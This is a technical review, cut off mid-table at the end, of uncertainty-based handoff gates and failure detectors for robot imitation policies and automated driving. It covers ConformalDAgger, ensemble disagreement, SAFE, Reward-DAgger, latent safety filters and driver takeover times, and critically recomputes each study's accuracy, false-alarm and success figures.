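*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses conditions that change during use. Its method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot proposes and adjusts the width to be just enough to contain the expert's action in a target share of steps, usually 90%. When the interval becomes wider than a threshold $\tau$, the robot asks for help. The method needs only one policy, not an ensemble.

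Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses allowed, here 10%, $p$ the probability that the expert acts at the current step, and $\gamma$ a step size, which may also vary. The interval changes only at steps where the expert acts. If the expert's action lies beyond an edge of the interval, that edge moves away from the robot's action by $(\gamma/p)(1-\alpha)$. Otherwise it moves closer by $(\gamma/p)\,\alpha$. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the expert acts in one step out of five, a miss widens the interval by $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ and a hit narrows it by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so nine hits offset one miss. Dividing by $p$ makes each step with an expert action count as five, which compensates for the steps without one.

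The theory promises that the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ in the long run, even if the expert's behavior changes in arbitrary ways. With a constant step size $\gamma$, a constant $p$ and errors no larger than $B$, the gap after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{B + \gamma/p}{\gamma\,T}.$$

If $B$ is 0.1, the bound is $15/T$ for the numbers above. After 1,500 steps the share of misses is within one percentage point of 10%, but after 100 steps it could still be 25%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are short, and they reset the interval at the start of every episode. The guarantee can also hold only on average over the randomness in when the expert acts, because the interval never changes in a run where the expert never acts.

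Even perfect coverage would not make the robot safe at a given step, because the misses may be rare overall and still all fall on the few steps where an error causes a collision.

Zhao and colleagues tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated arm that had to place a cup. After several episodes, the expert began placing the cup somewhere else. In that episode, the share of steps with expert control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action in at most 40% of steps, and this later fell to 20%. Intervals of three standard deviations around the ensemble's action missed it in up to 100% of steps, and this later fell to 40%. ConformalDAgger also learned the new goal faster.

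Ensemble disagreement was unlikely to reveal the change in the expert's goal. The arm was in familiar positions and all the members had learned the old goal, so they agreed on an action that was now wrong. ConformalDAgger detected the change because the simulated expert stepped in unprompted in 20% of the steps, and those actions revealed the error. Without them, an interval that started out narrow would have stayed narrow, and the robot would not have asked for help. When the expert kept the same goal, or when only the arm's starting position changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

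In a trial with a physical arm, a person first demonstrated wiping a line off a whiteboard in straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested clearly more help after the switch, and the arm's zigzag after retraining was more distinct than it was with EnsembleDAgger's gate. However, the "ensemble" in this trial was three samples from a single diffusion policy.

The conformal update calibrates the interval, but it does not choose $\tau$ or keep the robot within a budget. Zhao and colleagues tuned $\tau$ by hand so that the robot would ask for help only occasionally before the expert changed. They chose 0.06 for the cup task. At 0.03, both EnsembleDAgger and ConformalDAgger asked for help in 70–80% of steps even in the first episode, when nothing had changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger missed the change of goal altogether, whereas ConformalDAgger still adapted at values up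 to about 0.15.

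## Studies that score disagreement as a predictor of failure

A threshold can work only if the disagreement score rises before failures and stays low otherwise. To test this, researchers let a policy run without interruption, record the score at every step and note whether each run succeeds. They can then try any number of scores and thresholds on the same recordings. Lee and Har tested their perturbed copies of a single model this way.

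*SAFE* (2025), a comparison of failure detectors for large robot models, uses the highest score in each run because a single crossing of the threshold triggers an alarm. This can make a useless score look good if failed runs last longer than successful ones. Suppose a random score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each step. If successful runs end after 100 steps and failed runs continue to a limit of 300, the score crosses the threshold in 95% of the failed runs and 63% of the successful ones. That gives it a balanced accuracy of 66%, although it contains no information about the robot. A timer that raises an alarm at step 101 would classify every run correctly, but the alarm may come long after the robot has failed.

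### How rare failures produce false alarms

A gate with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a balanced accuracy of 90% however often the robot would fail, but the share of its alarms that are correct depends on the failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 runs would fail, the gate raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third are correct. If 500 would fail, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% are correct.

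Researchers often test on a much higher proportion of failures than a working robot would have. The physical trials in *SAFE*, for example, used 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. If the failures are of the same kind, the detection and false-alarm rates should carry over to a robot that fails less often, but the share of alarms that are correct falls as failures become rarer. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, a gate that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs will raise about 111 false alarms for each failure it catches. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

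### Watching a simulated car

Ensemble disagreement predicted very well when a simulated car that steered by camera would leave the road. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it on recordings of 265 such failures. Some happened in extreme weather, such as snow at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks steering. The ensemble members had trained only on sunny images, and disagreement was the variance of their steering angles.

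Grewal and colleagues compared the ensembles with dropout and with two monitors from earlier work. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. ThirdEye looks for anomalies in attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the steering.

Each monitor's threshold comes from a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, fitted to that monitor's scores in normal sunny driving. For the ensembles, the threshold is the value that 99.9% of normal scores should stay below according to this curve. Fitting a curve allows such a high threshold to be set with little data, but only if the curve fits well in the tail, where there are hardly any scores to check it against.

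They summarized the results with the $F_3$ score. If $P$ is the precision, or share of alarms that are right, and $R$ is the detection rate,

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}.$$

This formula penalizes missed failures much more than false alarms. A monitor that catches every failure but half of whose alarms are false scores 91%, while one that catches half the failures and raises no false alarms scores 53%.

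The table gives averages over the three sets of failures. The first three columns also average over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Precision | Detection rate | $F_3$ | $F_3$, 1 second ahead | $F_3$, 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76% | 81% | 69% |
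| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 89% | 61% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 69% | 62% |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false. More passes didn't help, with $F_3$ at 73% for 64 passes and 74% for 128. The ensemble of five was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes, because its networks were small enough to run in parallel.

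The car drove at 30 miles an hour, and earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds' warning was enough to avoid a failure. In milder weather, the ensemble of five predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead, and the ensemble of 50 did no better. The larger ensemble's advantage came from extreme weather, where it raised no false alarms, while 58% of the smaller ensemble's alarms were false. SelfOracle also beat the smaller ensemble in extreme weather, with an $F_3$ of 92% against 87%, so the paper's claim that ensembles perform best under all conditions holds only for the larger one.

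These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's confidence level by its results on the test failures, which nobody could do in advance. This matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every level tested. The researchers also seem to have used the same normal laps to set the thresholds and to count false alarms, with only one such lap for each set of failures. The ensemble never drove the car. When a faulty network was driving, the fault was in that network alone, so those laps could not test whether disagreement catches mistakes that all the members share.

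By contrast, the diffusion-policy ensembles of Lee and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of only 55–60%. Lane keeping usually has one right steering angle, so the members tend to agree when they have all learned the task. Grewal and colleagues also set the threshold on new drives rather than on the members' training data.

### Two different systems on real roads

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compared a car's own steering system with a separate neural network. It used 420 hours of recordings from 16 Teslas driving on the first version of Autopilot, including about 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took over or the system gave up control. The network learned to predict the steering angle from changes in the video over the preceding second.

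Their disagreement score works as follows:

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees and divide them by 10.
2. Take the difference between them in each video frame.
3. Add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.

The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees. At this threshold, the score distinguished one-second windows near a disengagement from other windows with 90.4% accuracy. "Near" meant from five seconds before the disengagement to one second after it.

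The 90.4% figure is an accuracy over windows, although the abstract presents it as the share of predicted disengagements among those that human annotators had labeled as challenging. Half the windows came from disengagement periods, which are much rarer on the road. The recordings contain about 15 disengagements an hour, so roughly 93 of an hour's 3,600 seconds lie near one. If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 9.6%, the score correctly flags 84 of those seconds and wrongly flags about 337 others, so only one flagged second in five is right. The last second of each period may also be too easy to predict, because the driver is already steering by then.

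*Arguing Machines* is still useful evidence that disagreement carries information about real driving, even without access to the main system's internals. Two systems with different designs are also less likely than copies of one network to make the same mistakes. But they may disagree because one of them is worse, or because they prefer slightly different positions in the lane. The two systems in the study also weren't fully independent, because the second network learned from Autopilot's steering.

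Two networks with different designs can make many of the same errors. Fridman and colleagues compared two classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on the image benchmark ImageNet and found that they gave different labels to 23.3% of the images. If a person who is always right labels those images, ResNet's error rate falls from 25.2% to 10.7%. Giving the person the same number of randomly chosen images lowers it only to 19.3%, so disagreement is a good way to choose images for the person. But both networks gave the same wrong label to the remaining 10.7% of all images, which make up 42% of ResNet's errors.

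Takeovers are also an imperfect record of danger. A driver may take over to leave the highway, or may fail to notice a real problem. HG-DAgger's threshold has a similar weakness, because it comes from the moments when a driver took control.

In *BATON* (2026), a newer benchmark of takeovers in everyday driving, the best model caught 28% of takeovers when allowed one false alarm per hour. The median warning for the takeovers it caught came three seconds ahead, the earliest the test allowed. The models aren't ensembles, but the result suggests that much of the apparent accuracy in this kind of task can disappear when false alarms have to be rare.

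### Robot arms and the missing ensembles

Three recent comparisons of failure detectors for robot arms include no ensemble of separately trained policies: *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), *SAFE* and *VLA-FAIL*. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues say they left ensembles out of their tests of a method called FAIL-Detect because ensembles take a lot of computation to run and because random network distillation had detected unfamiliar inputs better in earlier work. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and a large imitation error suggests an unfamiliar input.

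All three instead test repeated sampling, in which one policy produces several plans from different random noise. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ensemble sampling", although all the plans come from the same weights. A poor result for repeated sampling is therefore only weak evidence against a real ensemble.

The best-known sampling score in these papers is STAC. It compares the plans from one step with those from the next, over the period that both cover. The score rises if the policy keeps changing its plan for the same future moment. Xu and colleagues used 256 plans per step to compute STAC, which took 1.45 seconds. FAIL-Detect's best score, logpZO, took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. It measures how unlikely the current observation is according to a model of the successful demonstrations.

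In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate in 9 of 16 comparisons and STAC in 4. STAC usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have ended, so a timer might have been about as useful. The best score in each test averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on two physical tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the physical tests because it was too slow.

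The physical tests also show that a conformal threshold can become less reliable when conditions change. Most scores did worse with thresholds set on runs in the original conditions after the researchers crumpled the towel or replaced it with one of a new color. In some cases, the scores flagged nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds on successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but a robot in a new setting doesn't have such runs yet.

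### New tasks and new policies

*SAFE* provides the strongest evidence for using sampling as a backup on new tasks. It tested several vision-language-action models on simulated tasks and kept some tasks out of the detectors' training data. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Score | Tasks in the detector's training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
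| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Distance to stored features | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE's classifier | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The spread of sampled actions was worst on familiar tasks but lost almost nothing on new ones, where it did about as well as logpZO. SAFE's own detector, a small classifier that reads the robot model's internal features, was best on new tasks. It had an advantage, because it learned from recordings of failed runs as well as successful ones. (The versions of logpZO and the distance score in this test also used failures, but sampling needs none.)

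In the paper's measurements, sampling ten plans took one model 1.5 times as long as sampling a single plan, and another 2.2 times as long. A robot with long action chunks could probably tolerate that delay, although the paper concludes that sampling requires too much computation for real robots.

Park and colleagues found a wider gap in favor of classifiers. On new tasks in simulation, four sampling scores had a balanced accuracy of 49% to 73% with three robot models, while Park and colleagues' classifier reached 71% to 89%. Their classifier, too, had learned from failures.

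A detector's rank can also depend on which policy it watches. *VLA-FAIL* tested its scores on two robot models, X-VLA and π0.5, on a simulated benchmark with altered scenes and instructions. The sampling methods used 32 samples per step and were too slow to run live, so the researchers computed them on recordings. These are the average precisions:

| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.45 |
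| Entropy of 32 samples | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Overlap of single plans | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| VLA-FAIL, overlap plus familiarity | 0.94 | 0.72 |

STAC was nearly perfect with one model and ranked last with the other. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because an uninformative score has an average precision equal to the share of runs that fail, and that share differs between the models. But this can't explain why the ranking reversed. A team that changes its policy should therefore retest its detector.

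Comparing single plans takes almost no computation and did about as well here as VLA-FAIL's full method. But the full method gave earlier warnings with X-VLA and was more reliable across six tasks on physical robots.

### Comparisons that do include an ensemble

The direct evidence about ensembles in robot manipulation comes mostly from papers that propose a rival gate, such as those of Lee and colleagues and Heo and colleagues. Two papers from 2026 add to this evidence. *Reward-DAgger* includes ThriftyDAgger's policy ensemble in its comparison, and *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues) includes disagreement between policies' actions.

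Huang and colleagues argue that any score based only on actions will miss some failures. The cables that move a surgical instrument can stretch and stick, so the instrument may not move as commanded. Every policy in an ensemble could then agree on the right command while the needle slips. Their detector learns how the camera view normally changes after a given series of commands and raises an alarm when the real change doesn't match what it learned to expect.

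With a camera on the wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a higher detection rate than any other method tested. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, it would raise about 48 true alarms and 24 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be correct. However, the researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 test failures, for example by forcing the gripper open, and such failures may be easier to detect than the policy's own mistakes.

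### Unfamiliar, undecided or consistently wrong

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* addresses false alarms caused by harmless novelty and by having several good actions to choose from. Its method raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for a while and the sampled actions are also uncertain.

It measures the uncertainty of the actions with entropy instead of variance. Suppose a policy samples ten steering commands, and five are −1 and five are +1 because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Their variance is 1. If the ten commands are instead spread evenly from −1 to +1, the variance is only 0.41, although the policy now seems to have no clear plan. If we sort the commands into ten bins, the entropy is higher in the second case ($\ln 10 \approx 2.30$) than in the first ($\ln 2 \approx 0.69$).

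VLA-FAIL combines its two scores in the opposite way and raises an alarm if either is high. The choice makes a large difference when failures are rare. Suppose two independent scores each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 50 of 1,000 runs would fail:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
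| Either score high | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |

Requiring both saves the operator's time but misses 16 more failures. Real scores usually overlap, so the difference will tend to be smaller.

Neither rule helps when a policy is confidently wrong in a familiar scene. *VLA-FAIL* states that its method can miss a robot that calmly stops or ignores its instructions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that STAC caught only 12% of failures when a policy failed in a consistent way at covering an object. Adding a vision-language model that watched the video for progress raised the detection rate to 82% in one version, with false alarms in 20% of successful runs, and to 88% in another, with false alarms in 11%. An ensemble would do better than STAC alone only if its members didn't all make the same confident mistake.

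### What recordings cannot show

In a recording, the robot carries on after an alarm, and the researcher only learns later that it failed. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *LM-X* an average of 1.54 seconds between warning and failure for their robot model, which estimates its own uncertainty without an ensemble. That may be enough for an automatic stop but leaves a person very little time. Huang and colleagues' detector raised its alarms about one second after the failure had begun, too late to prevent it but possibly in time to prevent further harm. Whether a warning leaves enough time depends on who or what takes over, and recordings don't include a takeover.

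A recording also can't show whether the fallback would have done better. For the gate with 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, a fallback that rescues 60% of the flagged runs that would have failed and spoils 5% of those that would have succeeded saves 27 runs and loses about five. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a fallback that rescues 30% and spoils 20% saves about 14 runs and loses 19, so the robot would do better without the gate.

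*Centaur* (2025) tested fallbacks for a self-driving system with several measures of uncertainty. The best measure identified 62.8% of the failures. Switching to a fallback lowered the driving score with every measure. The score fell further with measures that identified more failures, because the fallback drove too cautiously.

A handoff also changes the rest of the run. A person may return the arm to a position that the policy would never have reached alone, and the ensemble may disagree there too. Recordings of uninterrupted runs can't show how often the gate would then trigger another handoff. To find out, researchers have to let the gate trigger handoffs on the robot and compare the results with runs in which it only logs alarms.

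## Trials on physical robots

Trials in which the gate triggers real handoffs can measure two success rates. The robot's success rate when working alone, after training on the corrections, shows whether the handoffs came at moments that improved the policy. Its success rate with a helper shows whether they came early enough to prevent failures.

### A surgical robot that calls its operator

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a red cable in a figure eight around four pegs. Each of the five policies in the ensemble received a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and output a two-dimensional movement. The ensemble started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps with a budget of 1%. At each handoff, a person took over using the robot's hand controls.

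The main comparison was the human-gated HG-DAgger. A third policy learned from the demonstrations alone.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Human steps per run with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0/15 | – | – |
| HG-DAgger | 10/15 | 15/15 | 2.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 12/15 | 15/15 | 1.5 |

A gap of two runs in 15 could easily be due to chance, and 15 straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. But ThriftyDAgger did about as well as a person who watched the whole time, which is a good result for a gate meant to free that person for other work.

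The gate also seems to have raised few false alarms. The published mean and standard deviation of handoffs per run are only consistent with two runs having one handoff, two having two, and 11 having none. Since the same policy failed in three of 15 runs on its own, probably only about one of the four runs with handoffs would have succeeded without help.

We can't tell how much disagreement contributed to this, because the gate also used a learned risk score. Hoque and colleagues tested the two triggers separately only in simulation. The policy trained on demonstrations alone received no extra data to make up for the missing corrections, so its score of 0/15 shows that corrections helped, but not that the gate triggered them at good moments.

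### Corrections for a robot that can't read the instruction

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, EnsembleDAgger needed more human control than HG-DAgger. The paper also tested what the robot learned from the corrections, which a person made with a hand-held controller. Each method collected the same number of corrected runs, and a small extra network then learned to adjust the original policy's actions.

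In the cup task, each method had 40 test runs, half with a clear instruction about which bin to use and half with an ambiguous one. The original policy succeeded in 14 runs. The policy retrained on EnsembleDAgger's corrections succeeded in 18, and the one retrained on HG-DAgger's succeeded in 21. The difference between these two could again be due to chance.

Both results are well below the 34 successes of the study's own method, but the gap is weak evidence about the ensemble's timing. The original policy acts on camera images and doesn't receive the instruction, so even with flawless movements it would put the cup in the requested bin only about half the time. The study's own method uses the instruction and succeeded in 30 of 40 runs before any retraining, so most of its lead came from that. Its 34 successes also include runs in which the user answered a question, so they don't measure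 the robot's performance alone.

### Watching the task instead of the policy

*Reward-DAgger* (October 2026) doesn't use the policy's uncertainty at all. A vision-language model called Robometer watches the camera video, reads the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate triggers a handoff in two situations:

- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 estimates and is now at least 0.05 below its highest value in that period, as when the robot drops a cup.
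- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 estimates, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The trend is the rank correlation between progress and time. It is 1 if every estimate is higher than the one before and −1 if every estimate is lower. The limits are −0.9 for a fall and 0 for a lack of progress. If progress goes from 0.60 to 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40, the correlation is −1 and the drop is 0.20, so this window would trigger a handoff.

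The first test used recordings of four simulated household tasks, with 150 runs of each. For every gate, the researchers tried many thresholds and formed a detection frontier from those for which no other threshold was both more accurate and earlier to raise an alarm. The progress gate had the highest peak balanced accuracy on all four tasks, at least 96% on each, and its frontier was above or level with those of ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other methods. logpZO came closest, doing about as well at some settings that raise early alarms.

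More accurate alarms came later, however. On one task, the progress gate's alarms came, on average, 18% of the way through the maximum run length at a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 39% of the way through at a balanced accuracy of 95%.

The researchers then used one setting, chosen on simulated tasks, for a physical arm controlled by a large pretrained policy. After a handoff, a person controlled the arm for the rest of the run. The policy trained on the corrections, and the whole process ran for two rounds. These are the success rates of the robot alone, before training and after each round:

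| Task | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65 → 75 → 80% | 65 → 70 → 55% | 65 → 75 → 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20 → 30 → 40% | 20 → 25 → 25% | 20 → 35 → 40% |
| Moving bread to a bowl | 35 → 40 → 45% | 35 → 35 → 50% | 35 → 20 → 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75 → 85 → 90% | 75 → 70 → 80% | 75 → 70 → 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a difference of five percentage points is a single run. ThriftyDAgger's lead on the bread task is one run, and its decline in stacking is two. Over all four tasks, the original policy succeeded in 39 of 80 runs. The final policies succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger. Reward-DAgger's nine-run lead over ThriftyDAgger is fairly large, but not large enough to rule out chance.

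Robometer's training data included the same or closely related examples of the first three tasks. The gate also worked on the basket task, which was new to Robometer.

### How often the gates interrupted good runs

*Reward-DAgger* reports that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often triggered handoffs in runs that were going well, while its own gate rarely did. It gives no counts, but we can work some out from its figures for the return on human effort, which it defines as

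$$\frac{\text{success rate with help}}{1 + \text{share of runs with a handoff}}.$$

For ThriftyDAgger's final stacking policy, this measure is 0.513. With 20 runs, the only combination that gives this value is success with help in all 20 and a handoff in 19, since $1/(1+0.95) = 0.513$. The robot alone completed 11 of the 20 runs, so at most nine of the 19 handoffs came in runs that would have failed, and at least ten were false alarms.

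The same calculation for all four tasks gives these totals for the final policies:

| Out of 80 runs | ThriftyDAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 42 | 51 |
| Success with help | 72 | 78 |
| Runs with a handoff | 62 | 39 |
| False alarms, at least | 26 | 10 |

So ThriftyDAgger's gate interrupted at least 62% of the runs that would have succeeded. Reward-DAgger's interrupted at least 20%, which is much better but still too often to be described as "rarely". The calculation assumes that both published figures come from the same 20 runs, as the paper states. If they do, one of the paper's 36 values for the return on human effort, the one for Diff-DAgger before training, must be wrong.

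In these 80 runs, an annotator judged whether a person could still have saved the run at the moment of each alarm, but nobody took over. The success rates with help are therefore estimates that leave out any mistakes the person might have made. ThriftyDAgger's false alarms may have come from its risk score rather than from disagreement.

The progress gate has the opposite weakness, because it can detect a failure only after progress has stopped or reversed. The robot may therefore keep missing a grasp for several seconds before the handoff. That delay is acceptable when the robot is picking up a marker, but not when it is handling a glass, which could fall before the gate detects a failure. The paper suggests adding a model that predicts failures.

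### Avoiding unfamiliar states before reaching them

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses ensemble disagreement in a safety filter. The filter checks each action proposed by a policy or a person and, if the action could lead to danger, replaces it with one from a learned fallback policy.

The filter relies on a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how an action will change that state. In a toy example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the model's data, and the model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

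To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks, five for the robot arms, to predict the next latent state. Each outputs a mean and a variance, which together describe a probability distribution $p_k$. The disagreement score is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

where $H(p) = -\ln \int p^2$ is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is high when the members' combined prediction is much more spread out than their individual predictions.

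For two members that predict the same standard deviation $s$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the score simplifies to $\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/4s^2}}$. If their mean predicted positions are 1 centimeter apart and each predicts a standard deviation of 0.25 centimeters, the score is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. With a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, the score is only 0.03. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, even though the gap in the second is small compared with the noise that both members predict.

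Conformal prediction then sets a limit $\epsilon$ on this score using recorded runs that the networks didn't train on. For the physical robot, Seo and colleagues used 30 such runs. They took the 90th percentile of the scores within each run and set the limit to the 28th lowest of these 30 values. In a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than a tenth of the steps exceed the limit. This guarantee covers false alarms but not misses, as with other conformal thresholds.

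A simple gate would wait until the score exceeds the limit. The filter instead treats states above the limit as failures, just like a fallen tower, and plans to avoid both. Each state has a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a known failure or too unfamiliar. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

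where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$.

Suppose a robot arm is in a state with a margin of 3 and can pull a block left or right. Pulling left leads through margins of 2, 1 and −1, with no way back after the first step. Pulling right leads through margins of 2, 2 and 1. The current state has a value of 1 because the arm can still go right, where the lowest margin is 1. The first state on the left has a value of −1, although its own margin is 2, so the filter blocks the pull to the left while the margin is still positive.

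The fallback policy learns to choose the highest-value actions from imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps. When the robot is running, the fallback policy replaces a proposed action if the action's disagreement score exceeds $\epsilon$ or if the predicted next state's value is near or below zero.

### From simulated blocks to a Jenga tower

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version of the filter from 1,000 starting positions:

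| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement score | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Ordinary variance prevented slightly more failures than the new score but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. It made the filter too cautious, which Seo and colleagues attribute to variance not separating randomness from a lack of knowledge. In the simpler task of steering a toy car, balanced accuracy was 94% with the new score and 93% with variance.

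The limit mattered more than the choice of score there. Raising the calibrated limit by 0.3 reduced the new score's balanced accuracy to 71%, and lowering the limit by the same amount reduced it to 90%.

In the physical trial, a robot arm played Jenga, in which it had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues then took 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed their commands with a filter switched on. The tower collapsed in 4 of the 50 replays with the full filter and in 41 of 50 with a filter that accounted only for known failures.

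This is strong evidence that using disagreement helped, because the two filters differed mainly in whether they used it. They also had different limits on the value, but the weaker filter's limit made it step in sooner, which should have improved its results.

The trial tested only runs already known to fail, so it didn't measure false alarms. The recorded commands also couldn't adapt to the filter's corrections, so it is unclear how often the arm would have finished the task. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still carefully tilt and pull blocks with the filter on, but Seo and colleagues give no counts. The tower had the same arrangement as in training.

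The fallback policy can fail too, particularly if the robot starts in an unfamiliar scene. Seo and colleagues therefore propose a second handoff, in which the robot halts and asks for a person if the fallback action's disagreement score is also above the limit. In their examples, the robot kept working when the target block had a slightly different color but halted when the scene looked very different. They didn't measure how reliably this works.

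### A rule-based backup for chemistry tasks

A fallback controller can be a fixed program rather than a learned policy. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used one that moves a robot arm through the phases of a laboratory task one by one. It is slower than the learned policies but behaves predictably. The tasks were lifting a container such as a vial, moving it from one instrument to another, and inserting a vial into a rack.

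The ensemble had up to 15 policies, each trained on a random quarter of the 4,000 demonstrations for a task, so any two shared only about a quarter of their training examples. But software had generated all 4,000 from ten human demonstrations, so any gaps in those ten could still affect every policy.

The robot normally executes the average of the policies' actions. The switch to the backup works as follows:

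1. Record the variance of each of the seven action components in successful runs, and set a threshold for each component at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile.
2. Flag a component if its variance exceeds the threshold in at least eight of the last nine or ten steps, depending on the task.
3. Hand control to the rule-based program if more than two components have a flag.

The second step prevents a switch whenever the policies disagree briefly, as they often do during a grasp. These are the success rates in simulation, averaged over 300 runs per setting:

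| Task | One policy | 15 policies, no backup | With backup, 90th percentile | With backup, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 76% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Moving | 68% | 83% | 97% | 91% |
| Inserting a vial | 21% | 42% | 68% | 60% |

Averaging across the ensemble, without any handoff, produced much of the improvement over a single policy. Handing off to the rule-based backup program helped further in every task, most of all in the hardest one. In that task the strictest threshold worked best, perhaps because it detected more failures, or perhaps only because the program is better at the task and should do more of it. Separating these explanations would require testing the program alone or switching to it at random moments, and Jones and colleagues report neither test.

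In the lifting task, the handoff itself occasionally caused an accident because it came at a bad moment and the backup program tipped the object over. In the insertion task, the backup program raised the success rate but did not make the robot safer. With 15 policies and the strictest threshold, the robot still dropped or badly tilted the vial in about 23% of runs. Sometimes a policy left a vial slightly crooked in the rack without enough disagreement to trigger the switch, and the backup program couldn't always correct it afterwards.

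All these results are from simulation. The physical trial was a demonstration of the moving task in which the policies, with no further training, ran in the simulator and sent joint positions to a real arm. Jones and colleagues describe the transfer as successful but don't report the number of runs, how many succeeded or how often the backup took over. The demonstration shows that the system can control a real arm but provides no evidence that the handoffs made the arm safer.

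## Studies of the people who take over and of when they are called

In the *SAFE-CHEM* simulations, the backup program took control at the next step and still sometimes tipped an object over because the handoff came at a bad moment. A person takes longer to respond because they have to look at the scene, understand what is going wrong and choose an action, and the robot's situation may get worse in the meantime. If a gate correctly raises an alarm two seconds before a tray slips from a robot's grip, a program could set the tray down in time, but a person who needs three seconds would be too late.

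### How long a driver needs

The best measurements come from automated driving, where a driver may read or watch a video until the car asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time ran from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, so people take longer when they have more time.

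Comparisons within the studies show what changes the average:

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
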